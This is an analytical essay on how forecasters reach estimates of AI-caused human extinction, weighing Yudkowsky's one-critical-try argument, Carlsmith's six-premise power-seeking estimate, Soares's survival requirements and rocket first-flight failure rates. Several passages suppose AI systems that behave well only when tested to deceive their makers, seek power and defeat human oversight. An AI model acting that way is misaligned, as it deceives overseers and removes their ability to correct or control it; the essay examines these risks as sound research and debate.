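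Langosco also sketches how a pessimist can allow for error and still end up at 90 percent. Nearly every concrete future the pessimist imagines ends in extinction, so the argument taken on its own puts the chance of extinction at 99 percent. The pessimist admits that the model behind this figure is "almost certainly wrong", but expects most surprises to make things worse. Some surprises would help, such as faster progress in understanding what happens inside AI systems, wider concern among scientists, or regulation that buys ten more years. Each of these is unlikely, but there are many, and together they might add up to 10 percent. Langosco presents this as reasonable thinking without adopting the numbers, and does not personally go above 90 percent.

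In this sketch, nearly all the confidence comes from the case in which the model is wrong. If the model has only a 10 percent chance of being right, an overall figure of 90 percent requires catastrophe to be 89 percent likely when the model is wrong. That makes sense only if "wrong" means wrong about details. According to Langosco, a high estimate needs just two beliefs: that humans go extinct by default if they mishandle a superhuman AI, and that they are not prepared to handle one. A pessimist can be mistaken about nearly everything else and keep both. But either belief could also be false, and the idea of default failure gives no reason to expect catastrophe in that case. It makes the pessimists' argument more likely to be sound by reducing the number of things they have to be right about.

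Langosco adds that 90 percent is not much harder to justify than 30 percent, because the risk of extinction from an ordinary new technology is close to zero, so anyone at 30 percent has already moved most of the way to 90. In odds terms this is partly right. Moving from 0.1 percent to 30 percent takes evidence about 430 times more likely in a doomed world than in a safe one, while moving from 30 to 90 percent takes only another factor of 21. But one argument may be unable to supply both factors. If it has a 20 percent chance of being worthless, it can raise someone's estimate from 0.1 percent to at most about 80 percent, however strong it would be if sound.

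### Mistakes that would remove the danger

In the comments on *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, one reader objected that the claim of failure by default depends on a theory that critics dispute, in which an accident leaves the world with a superintelligence that has more or less random goals. Without any model, the reader could just about accept a 50 percent chance of failure. The reader granted that a very high estimate would follow if past accidents were a good guide to existential catastrophe, but said that whether they are is the main point at issue. Langosco replied that the post was never meant to establish failure by default without a model, and agreed that it should not convince a skeptic by itself.

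Another reader compared the dispute to one about a bomb that someone might build from a hypothetical, highly reactive chemical. The doubters suspect that nobody can manufacture the chemical, or that it won't react. They don't think the bomb would be easy to defuse, or that everyone would leave it alone.

It matters which mistakes the pessimists have made, because they could be wrong about how an AI would defeat humanity, or about which strange aims it would have, and the danger would remain. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) finds it very unlikely that events will follow Yudkowsky's stories, in which an AI suddenly overpowers everyone with molecular machines, but he does not conclude that humanity is safe. By the time such an AI exists, he expects earlier AIs either to have transformed human research or to be capable of killing people "in more boring ways".

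Other mistakes in the pessimists' theory would remove the danger altogether. Ordinary training may give AI systems acceptable aims, or people may never build the kind of systems that pessimists fear. Greater intelligence may also bring less power than they expect. One of Langosco's readers argued that intelligence has diminishing returns, since a superintelligence has no advantage at tic-tac-toe, and so humans could use weaker, carefully restricted AIs to hold off a stronger one. Another reader questioned in 2023 whether advanced AI would plan and act in the world, because the systems of the time did not, but companies now sell AI agents that do.

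The final number depends heavily on the balance between these two kinds of mistake. If a third of the pessimists' chance of being wrong comes from mistakes that remove the danger, catastrophe must be 81 percent likely in the other cases to keep the average at 54 percent. If half of it comes from such mistakes, the average can't reach 54 percent even if catastrophe is certain in the other half.

### The problem of having only one try

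If someone builds a superintelligence, and a badly aligned one could kill everyone, how often do people succeed at something this difficult without a second chance? Yudkowsky has long treated this question as central. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) does not claim that any part of alignment would be impossible with a hundred years and unlimited retries. In May 2026 he used three historical disasters to return to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

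The first disaster was the loss of Viking 1, which NASA landed on Mars in 1976. Its engineers could not go there to repair it, so they designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the aging battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction. Yudkowsky compares the radio link to the wings of an airplane, which hold the plane up without making it weightless. Similarly, a clever way of fixing a remote machine does not make the machine any less remote, and the fixing mechanism can fail too.

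By then, however, Viking 1 had worked for about six years. The Space Report's *Mars Missions* lists it as the first lander to operate successfully on Mars, and Popular Science's *Most Missions To Mars Don't Survive* notes that its twin, Viking 2, also landed safely. So although the mission illustrates an irreversible mistake, it also shows that NASA got an extremely difficult task right on its first attempt.

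NASA lost Mars Observer in 1993, 330 days into its flight and three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes for eleven months and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had learned from earlier probes and had tested equipment in conditions resembling space. It knew the relevant physics exactly, understood the fairly simple machinery, and had spent years thinking about what could go wrong. But no test on the ground reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky thinks AI companies are in a worse position in every respect, above all because their engineers understand an AI's thinking far less well than NASA's engineers understood valves and fuel.

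Yudkowsky's last case is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began building in 1929 to stop a sudden German attack. The forts did not cover the Ardennes forest. French commanders calculated that an army would need at least three days to cross it, and more probably a week, which would give France time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through the forest, and France fell. He uses this case against people who say that developers will get many tries at alignment because they will build many AI systems. French soldiers had many chances to fight German soldiers, but France had only one chance to win the war. Similarly, the founders of a shoe company can test any number of shoes but have only one chance to make the business work.

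Two commenters questioned this example. One, relying on military historians, said French planners wanted the line to force a single decisive battle in Belgium. It did, but the French army lost that battle. The other pointed out that Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked. In a war, one side's single attempt succeeds when the other's fails, so having only one try cannot by itself make failure more likely than success. The second commenter mostly agrees with Yudkowsky about AI, but thinks the danger comes from how hard the task is and how much the real situation differs from the tests.

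Yudkowsky's argument relies on a set of handicaps as well as the single try. He calls them "Murphy's curses," after the law that whatever can go wrong will. A project suffers from inaccessibility if nobody can reach it to make repairs, from novelty if it differs from everything before it, from rapidity if events happen faster than people can respond, and from ruin if a bad enough failure rules out another try. For AI he adds narrow margins for error and basic scientific confusion about how the systems think. The handicaps make each other worse, since a novel project produces more surprises and rapid events leave less time to deal with each one. Engineers can counter these handicaps with skill and a great deal of paranoia, but they cannot eliminate them.

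Yudkowsky also imagines asking a good aerospace engineer to make a highly contagious virus that stops people aging, using the same careful methods that get probes to Mars. The engineer would decline, because those methods start from a design that science strongly suggests will work, and nobody has such a design for the virus. He thinks science understands aging much better than it understands the inside of a language model.

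His argument then depends on whether lessons from weak AI systems apply to strong ones. People can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but what they learn must still hold for systems that could. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would be honest with a billion, because a clever thief would return the ten and wait. An AI able to reason about its situation could do the same. Yudkowsky holds that the step from today's AI to superintelligence is obviously much greater than the step from NASA's test chambers to space, which was enough to destroy Mars Observer.

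### How much people can learn beforehand

Most of the researchers whom commenters named as Yudkowsky's opponents agree that there will be a *first critical try*, a first attempt at which failure would be irreversible. Christiano accepts this, but he wrote in 2022 that Yudkowsky often confuses it with the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment before that attempt, which Christiano rejects. In his view, researchers can already study small-scale versions of alignment failure and see how much they still don't understand about what goes on inside AI systems. They can also study in advance an AI's tendency to behave well only to deceive its makers. Christiano sees no need for a sudden leap from weak to strong systems either, since companies can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually rises.

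Christiano still thinks that having only one critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, though not for science. Engineers usually solve a problem because their failures force them to, but companies can sell useful AI products without having solved alignment. He thinks people mostly don't know how hard the science is, because society has put so little work into it. He considers Yudkowsky's years of effort weak evidence that it is hard, because MIRI would probably also have failed at most of the problems that researchers in established fields routinely solve.

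The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, pointed out that a first critical try is not necessarily likely to fail. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water might contain a deadly poison and the drinker would not live to learn from it, but poison is so unlikely that nobody worries. In AI, Carlsmith places the critical try at the point where AI systems first become able to take over the world if they choose to. Humanity might prevent any single AI from ever reaching that point by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. Preventing a group of AIs from reaching it together is harder, partly because people may need some of those AIs to restrain the others. Carlsmith expects that some group will eventually reach it if development continues unchecked.

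People sometimes get complicated things right the first time. Carlsmith cites the moon landing and says that engineers generally manage this by practicing in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Whether AI developers can do the same is a separate question from whether they get only one try.

Yudkowsky's defenders accept this way of putting it, and say he has always asked whether people will learn *enough*. One of them compares his critics to someone who, when a painter wonders whether this month's sales will cover the rent, replies that selling paintings brings in money. But Yudkowsky then has to estimate how much people will learn, and one commenter complained that nothing in *Irretrievability* helps estimate how much will carry over from weaker AI systems to the dangerous ones. The researcher Sam Marks, whom some commenters had accused of misrepresenting Yudkowsky,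 agreed. After reading the essay, Marks still thinks that each level of AI capability brings some probability of irreversible disaster, and that work with weaker AIs can lower that probability substantially. In Marks's view, the size of the reduction depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones.

Gradual progress is useful only if the early steps provide evidence about the later ones. A commenter imagined physicists who fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They could not learn whether the full-sized bomb was safe by exploding one with a tenth of its power and then one with a fifth.

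In a long comment on *Irretrievability*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave the most detailed reasons for expecting little to carry over. An advanced AI, unlike a rocket, may recognize a test and behave well only there, so its good behavior is weak evidence of what it will do with real power. Even an AI that isn't faking good behavior in tests could change once it is running a company's research and arguing with thousands of copies of itself, because it will meet ideas that no test contained. New models also combine many changes at once, and small changes have caused unexpected failures in rockets. Kokotajlo thinks the danger can be reduced. More realistic tests would make the critical try less unfamiliar, and monitoring and backup measures would make a failure less damaging.

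Yudkowsky also does not address what another commenter considers perhaps the main hope of thoughtful optimists, that AI systems only slightly better than humans will do much of the alignment research. Christiano expects AI to accelerate this research greatly before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous. The commenter looked for a full answer from MIRI and could not find one, but suggested several that pessimists might give. For instance, AI may speed up the work of making AI stronger more than it speeds up alignment research, or people may be unable to trust an AI's work unless it is already aligned.

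### The record of first attempts

Rockets provide a long record of first attempts at something difficult. *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*, from Slingshot, a company with a launch database, reports that 18 of 40 new rockets since 2010 (45 percent) failed on their first flight. Older counts are similar. A 2006 article in The Space Review counted 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures among the first orbital attempts of each family of rockets. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* gives a loss rate of 50 percent for the first flights of brand-new rockets since 1990, though only 3 in 10 had failed since 2000.

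The first missions to Mars went worse. The Soviet Union failed nine times in a row, by The Space Report's count. The first American probe, Mariner 3, failed in November 1964 because its shroud did not come off, but Mariner 4 launched 23 days later and succeeded, according to RocketSTEM's *Mars Exploration Historical Timeline* (2020). Countries that started later could learn from others. In 2021, the United Arab Emirates' first Mars orbiter and China's Tianwen-1, which also landed a rover, both succeeded, according to Orbital Radar. Statista's *Mars* puts the failure rate at about 40 percent for all Mars missions up to NASA's InSight landing, including repeat attempts.

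These figures suggest that first attempts at hard engineering projects fail about half the time, and they give reason to distrust the builders' own forecasts. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* finds that new rockets fail significantly more often than formal risk assessments predict, because the assessments typically describe a mature rocket, after engineers have found and fixed its early faults. A handbook from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, similarly warns that estimates based on the reliability of a rocket's parts are often too optimistic. If AI companies make the same mistake, outsiders should discount their assurances.

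A pessimist could take the 45 percent failure rate as the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. With 80 percent trust in the argument, the overall probability of catastrophe would be 88 percent. Reaching 90 percent would take 83 percent trust, compared with 91 percent if the argument's failure meant certain safety. This does strengthen the pessimists' case, but the calculation is generous to them because it assumes that someone will build a superintelligence, that the first failure will be fatal, and that none of the pessimists' possible mistakes would remove the danger.

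The rocket record alone therefore supports a probability of failure near 45 percent. A figure above 90 percent requires another premise, such as that humanity faces many critical tries. Kokotajlo expects several, because each generation of AI will help to build the next, and a failure in any generation could be fatal. He gives people about a two-in-three chance of passing one critical try if their only other handicap is the usual over-optimism about projects. At those odds, failure is 56 percent likely over two independent tries and 91 percent likely over six. At the failure rate of new rockets, it passes 90 percent after four tries.

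But a rocket's flights are not independent. The table uses the individual results in Slingshot's list. The right-hand column leaves out every rocket that had already failed, since nobody could learn from a fatal failure of AI.

| Flight | Failures among all new rockets | Failures among rockets with no earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Second | 7 of 26 | 2 of 13 |
| Third | 1 of 18 | 0 of 8 |
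| Fourth | 2 of 13 | 1 of 8 |
| Fifth | 0 of 12 | 0 of 7 |

A rocket that works on its first flight usually keeps working. Combining the rates in the right-hand column gives a 59 percent chance of at least one failure in the first five flights, well short of 90 percent. The sample is small, and later flights mostly repeat a design that has already worked. If each generation of AI differs from the last as much as Kokotajlo expects, it is better compared to a new rocket's maiden flight, and the higher figures apply.

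A pessimist could instead argue that AI developers are much less competent at their task than rocket engineers are at theirs. The Aerospace Corporation (2019) found that experience is one of the most important influences on whether a launch succeeds. In Slingshot's list, all five new rockets in China's long-running Long March series succeeded on their first flights, while the first orbital rockets of the startups Firefly, Astra, ABL, Virgin Orbit and Isar all failed. The exceptions include Europe's Ariane 6 and Japan's H3, which failed despite their makers' experience, and China's privately built Tianlong-2, which succeeded.

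The answer therefore depends on which past projects are a fair comparison. Another writer in The Space Review argued in 2006 that rockets designed from scratch should be counted separately from those that improve on existing ones, because an all-new rocket from a new company is much harder to get into orbit. The FAA's draft guidance, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, defines similar vehicles as those that companies developed and launched in similar circumstances, but nobody has yet developed a superintelligence to compare with. A later article in The Space Review objected to judging modern rockets by the start of the Space Age, when essentially nobody knew how to build one, but for superintelligence those years may be the closest match. Even then, the 2006 count includes rockets from that period, among them the one that launched Sputnik, and it shows 25 successes in 48 first attempts.

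A former aerospace engineer, commenting on *Irretrievability*, estimated how much incompetence could change the odds. The engineer imagined a talented, well-funded team trying to land a probe on the Moon or Mars at the first attempt without ever thinking seriously about what might go wrong. Such a team might have a 6 to 12 percent chance of building a working upper stage for its rocket and a 2 to 4 percent chance of building a working lander. Its chance of doing both would be about 0.3 percent, so a single attempt would be more than 99 percent likely to fail. But the engineer was fairly optimistic about AI in another comment, so this estimate does not settle whether AI developers are that careless or their task is that hard.

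Kokotajlo combines several of these premises: the repeated critical tries, how little anyone understands AI, the secrecy of the companies and, most important, the race between them, which leaves no company willing to stop for a year of extra testing. He thinks the companies' current plans have an 80 or 90 percent chance of failing. His overall probability of doom is lower, because governments might still agree on rules that change those plans.

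## Many ways to fail, or many ways to survive

First attempts at hard engineering projects fail about half the time, but a project that needs many separate successes can be almost certain to fail even when each success is fairly likely. If a project has ten independent steps, each with a 60 percent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only 0.6 percent. Pessimists think surviving superintelligence is like this. They make a *disjunctive argument*, which holds that catastrophe is likely because any one of several routes is enough to lead to it. Many moderates see the case for catastrophe as a *conjunctive argument*, whose conclusion depends on several claims all being true.

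MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) quotes Jack Rabuck, who listened to a four-hour interview with Yudkowsky and noticed that Yudkowsky and the interviewer were talking past each other. The interviewer thought extinction required a long chain of events, so that preventing any one of them would save humanity, while Yudkowsky thought survival required such a chain. Each therefore found the outcome the other expected extraordinary and wanted extraordinary evidence for it.

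### What Soares thinks has to go right

Soares pictures humanity surviving because one careful organization builds an AGI, aligns it, and uses it to stop anyone else from destroying the world with another. He lists about fifteen things that have to go right for this to happen.

Four concern the state of the world. An early AGI must be able to protect the world without needing abilities too advanced to align. A leading organization has to know of this plan and accept it. It then needs time to build the AGI, align it and use it, so it probably has to be several years ahead of every rival, unless all the rivals are cautious and friendly. Finally, no government must prevent the plan from being carried out through clumsy interference.

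Five of the conditions concern the technical work. Alignment researchers must have a central role in how the organization builds its AGI. They must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and they must work productively. Their efforts must build on one another without taking too many years. They must also do much of this work before there is an AGI to study, unless the world can avoid deploying a misaligned AGI while they finish.

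The remaining six concern the organization itself. The team that first reaches AGI has to care about alignment in the right way, which Soares thinks rules out people who would "just raise the AGI with kindness". The organization has to tell real solutions from fake ones, probably under great pressure and while experts disagree. Staff have to recognize danger signs, and may need a lot of influence before anyone listens. The team also must not leak the technology, break up in a way that spreads it, or give away the insights that keep it ahead.

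Soares calls this a toy model and admits that some requirements can substitute for others. For example, a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team. Humanity might also avoid the alignment problem, perhaps by copying human brains into computers before anyone builds an AGI. He thinks such escapes are unlikely, but they keep the chance of survival from falling to zero however many requirements the list includes.

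Readers pointed out other omissions. One objected that Soares never states the premise that an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity, which the reader thought quite unlikely. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that human scientific ability is an accidental by-product of evolution and should be easy to surpass. In the board game Go, the last human victory over the best program came only about a year after a computer first beat a human professional. Another reader added that AGI might arrive later than MIRI expects, or that an alarming accident might lead to a huge effort to prevent disaster. Each of these possibilities would let humanity survive without meeting everything on the list.

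### One cause behind many failures

Multiplying the chances of meeting each requirement assumes that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the others. Soares agrees that this assumption is false. He thinks the requirements are linked mainly through humanity's general competence, since a world able to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the rest. He concludes that however many problems he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about that competence.

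A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose survival has ten requirements, and there is a 20 percent chance that the world is competent. In a competent world each requirement has a 97 percent chance of being met, and otherwise it has a 60 percent chance. The average is 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 67.4 percent. Someone who treats the requirements as independent will multiply this average by itself ten times and get a 2 percent chance of survival. The correct calculation works out each kind of world separately:

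P(survival) = 0.2 × 0.97¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.6¹⁰ = 0.147 + 0.005 = 0.152

| Number of requirements | Survival if independent | Survival with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9% | 15.2% |
| 20 | 0.04% | 10.9% |

The same beliefs about each requirement therefore give a 98 percent chance of catastrophe if the requirements are treated as independent, but only 85 percent, which is not near-certainty, once their common cause is included. Doubling the number of requirements divides the independent estimate of survival by about fifty, but lowers the correct estimate by less than a third.

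With ten requirements, a pessimist can still put the probability of catastrophe above 90 percent by giving a competent world less than about a 13 percent chance. If that chance is 5 percent, catastrophe is 96 percent likely. The result depends mostly on this one judgment, because about 97 percent of the survival probability in the original example comes from the competent world. Soares similarly says that the one thing he knows of that could bring down his whole argument is humanity rapidly becoming far more competent about AGI than it appears to be about everything else.

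His evidence that it won't includes the American response to Covid, in which the federal government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. He also observes that only a tiny part of the AI field works on alignment, and thinks most of that work doesn't engage with the lethal problems. This is some reason to expect incompetence, but it hardly helps us tell whether the chance of a competent world is 5 percent or 20 percent, and the pessimists' near-certainty depends on the difference. As an example on the other side, MIRI's essay notes that NASA has a high success rate with rocket launches, although each launch needs many things to go right at once. The essay does not present the disjunctive argument as a "knock-down argument" by itself.

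### Steps on the way to catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) took the opposite approach and asked what would have to happen for power-seeking AI systems to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power over people would help it | 65% |
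| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

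Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The total can never exceed the probability of the least likely premise, so with the third premise at 40 percent, the total would be only 40 percent even if the other five were certain. For the total to reach 90 percent, the six premises would have to average about 98 percent.

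Carlsmith lists several weaknesses of the method. The estimate is a minimum, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. For example, companies might release a dangerous system by accident. Carlsmith also suspects that specific visions of the future like this one usually turn out wrong, often in ways nobody discussing them considered. However, most of the people Carlsmith talks to about AI risk are unusually worried about it, which may distort the estimate in ways that are hard to correct.

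The 2.6 percent estimate from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog comes from a similar chain, in which someone builds superintelligent agents, three safeguards fail, and the AI wins:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026

If each of the five steps had a 90 percent chance, the total would be only 59 percent. Even if all three safeguards in the middle were certain to fail, the blogger's first and last probabilities would limit the total to 72 percent. A pessimist therefore has to reject nearly every number in the chain, including those for steps where the blogger already considers the dangerous outcome more likely.

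### The multiple-stage fallacy and its mirror image

Yudkowsky believes people can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying their probabilities. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at 2 percent. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50 percent chance of passing each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 74 percent. Trump went on to win the nomination.

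Yudkowsky finds three mistakes in reasoning of this sort. People fail to revise later probabilities enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. A candidate who has won four rounds is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, but this is hard to appreciate in advance. People also forget that an outcome can often happen without one of the listed stages. And they tend to choose middling probabilities for each stage, so a long enough list makes any outcome look unlikely, which tempts a skeptic to add more stages.

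The ten-requirement example shows how much later probabilities should rise as earlier requirements are met. At the start, each requirement has a 67 percent chance of being met. Once five have been met, the world is probably competent, and the sixth has an 87 percent chance. Once nine have been met, the tenth has a 95 percent chance. A forecaster who uses 67 percent for all ten makes Yudkowsky's first mistake and gets a 2 percent chance of survival instead of 15 percent.

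Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid mathematics, though, and several readers disliked calling it a fallacy. People can use the label to dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. One reader recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting competition, used the method all the time. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of Yudkowsky's text, concedes that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance, but says his error was in the probabilities for the last two stages.

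In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares applied this criticism to Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step will give each a probability of around one half. Multiplying those probabilities gives about 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith had also presented the argument in three steps as a check. His 5 percent lies between the two results, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the method.

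Soares showed how the opposite choice feels with a chain that ends in survival. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem turns out to be pretty easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent look moderate, but multiplied together they leave only a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Soares did not hold these numbers himself.

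Carlsmith replied that this example depends almost entirely on whether survival requires all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Overlooking such possibilities is Yudkowsky's second mistake in the opposite direction, and it matters even more when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Suppose a long list of requirements leaves a 2 percent chance of survival, but there is a 20 percent chance that humanity doesn't need to meet them all and would then survive half the time. The total chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 11.6 percent, which is too high for near-certainty of catastrophe.

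Carlsmith also argued that some claims really are conjunctive. It is no fallacy, for example, to multiply the chances of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack. The skill is in dividing an argument into its natural steps and, where one factor affects several of them, making that factor a separate step. For AI, Carlsmith's candidates for such a factor included a very fast rise in AI abilities, general incompetence, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most things. But Carlsmith saw little connection between how hard alignment is and when AGI arrives. Soares agreed that some arguments are naturally conjunctive and others disjunctive, but the two still disagreed about which kind describes AI.

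A common cause can also raise a low estimate of catastrophe. Bentham's Bulldog gives ordinary training a 30 percent chance of failing to align an AI, and better methods a 30 percent chance of failing after that. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that alignment is hard, and that each method fails 90 percent of the time if it is hard and about 4 percent of the time if it is easy. Each method still fails 30 percent of the time on average, but both fail 24 percent of the time instead of 9. The blogger's total would rise from 2.6 to about 7 percent. The blogger says that each number assumes the earlier safeguards have failed, so this correction applies only if the second 30 percent doesn't fully account for what the first failure would reveal about the difficulty of alignment. In both examples, the common cause makes the whole chain of steps more likely and so moves the estimate away from the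 extreme.

### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) describe four ways humanity might survive, any one of which would be enough. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable every system that aims to do so.

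Cappelen and colleagues compare the four layers to slices of Swiss cheese: a disaster gets through only if the holes line up. They multiply together the chances of each layer failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table gives their examples.

| Estimator | Scientific barrier | Ban | Safe goals | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
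| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

"Destroyed" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The term is narrower than "AI catastrophe" because it does not cover AI systems that take political control but leave people free in their personal lives.

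The philosophers use these numbers mainly against optimists. Someone who gives the first two stories together an 80 percent chance still needs a 75 percent chance of survival in the other two to keep the danger down to 5 percent. But very high estimates are just as hard to reach in this model. Even their pessimist, who gives each story a 10 percent chance, gets only to 66 percent. Reaching 90 percent with four equal chances requires giving each story no more than 2.6 percent. Anyone who gives any single story more than 10 percent, including one in which nobody builds superintelligence, must end up below 90 percent overall, whatever they think of the other three.

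Small disagreements about each story also produce large disagreements about the chance of destruction. The optimist gives each story nine times the chance that the pessimist does, and their estimates of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. Someone who gives each story a 5 to 25 percent chance gets a chance of destruction from about 32 to 81 percent (the paper mistakenly prints 24 percent for the lower figure).

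The best argument for a higher probability is that small risks add up over time. In the preprint, Cappelen and colleagues apply this argument to survival over thousands of years. Oversight relies on people, monitoring programs and shutdown switches, each of which can fail, and developers who make an AI safe tend to treat that as a reason to build a more powerful one. If oversight had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing fatally each year, the chance of destruction would be 63 percent over a thousand years and 95 percent over three thousand. This argument can legitimately lead to near-certainty, but only if the yearly risk never falls much, and it lends little support to an estimate like Soares's, which covers a lifetime.

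The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the four stories may not be the only ones. For example, several superintelligent systems might exist at once, with the aligned ones holding back the others. If the list is incomplete, the calculation gives only a maximum for the risk. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle and are willing to add a fifth story, but doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare the calculation to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a better party. The friend might stay away for some other reason, but that would be surprising. The comparison is weakened by the fact that people know from long experience why guests miss parties, while nobody has any experience of surviving superintelligence. A fifth story with a 10 percent chance would lower the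 pessimist's estimate from 66 percent to 59, and an estimate of 95 percent to 85.5.

### Counting each future once

Routes to catastrophe can overlap, so adding their probabilities can count the same future twice. If there are four routes, each with a 30 percent chance, adding them gives an impossible 120 percent. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one is 76 percent. If a single cause sets off either all of them or none, the chance is 30 percent, the same as for one route. We therefore can't infer much about the total risk from the number of routes unless we also know how much they overlap.

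*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates how a disaster starts from how it ends. It describes four kinds of beginning: an AI pursuing its own aims, people using AI to do harm, failures inside organizations, and competition that pushes unsafe systems into use. It distinguishes three endings: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The beginnings can interact and the endings can overlap, and the paper gives no probability for any of them.

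An estimator can turn the endings into a partition, a set of outcomes of which exactly one happens, by taking them in a fixed order. The estimator first asks how likely extinction is, then how likely a permanent loss of control is if people survive, and then how likely an irreversible collapse is if neither has happened. The remaining outcome is survival without collapse. If extinction has a 20 percent chance, and survivors would lose control a quarter of the time, the probability of AI catastrophe is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40 percent. Someone who instead adds 20 percent for extinction to 40 percent for "humans no longer in control" gets 60 percent, which counts extinction twice because the 40 percent already includes it.

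This separation also shows that each route in a disjunctive argument is itself a conjunctive argument. In Sienicki and Sienicki's illustration, a hazardous use of AI must have real effects, the effects must spread widely, people must fail to stop them, the damage must become a catastrophe for civilization, efforts to preserve or rebuild must fail, and the result must be permanent. They stress that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole route, and that extinction needs its own explanation because people live in so many places and conditions. If each of the six steps had a 70 percent chance given the ones before, the whole route would have a 12 percent chance of occurring. Four such routes, if independent, would give a 39 percent chance that at least one occurs, and it would take nineteen routes to pass 90 percent. Not every route needs all six steps, since some can happen together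 and a gradual loss of control may involve no sudden disaster. But a pessimist still has to say how likely each route is.

The number of ways to fail does not by itself determine the probability of failure. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite an "Anna Karenina principle" that there is only one way to give an AI the right goals and many ways to give it the wrong ones. There is also only one way to dial a telephone number correctly and many ways to misdial it, yet most calls reach the right person. The number of wrong answers matters when the choice among answers is more or less random. Training an AI is somewhere between dialing a known number and guessing one, and the two sides of the debate disagree about which it resembles more.

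### What a list of routes can establish

A list can show that near-certainty is not absurd, because if survival needed many unrelated successes, moderate doubts about each would add up to great confidence in failure. MIRI's essay claims little more than this for the disjunctive argument. A list can also set limits on the probability of catastrophe, if the probabilities assigned to its items are right. Premises that are together sufficient for catastrophe give a minimum, and a list of survival stories gives a maximum.

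But the choice of list can't settle the probability of catastrophe, because anyone can describe the same future in either form, and a person with consistent beliefs will get the same answer from both. Someone who finds Carlsmith's six probabilities plausible, and also accepts Soares's 50, 75 and 60 percent for three things that survival requires, believes that catastrophe is both about 5 percent likely and at least 77 percent likely. They have to change one set of numbers, and the arithmetic can't determine which. Soares recommends comparing a chain of steps to catastrophe with a chain of steps to survival as the way to counter the multiple-stage fallacy.

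His own estimate changed with the number of steps. Using Carlsmith's three-step version, he assigned the steps probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which gave a 77 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070. The six-step version gave him 69 percent. He thought both figures were too low, partly because he had probably been too uncertain about the later steps and partly because catastrophe could come by other routes.

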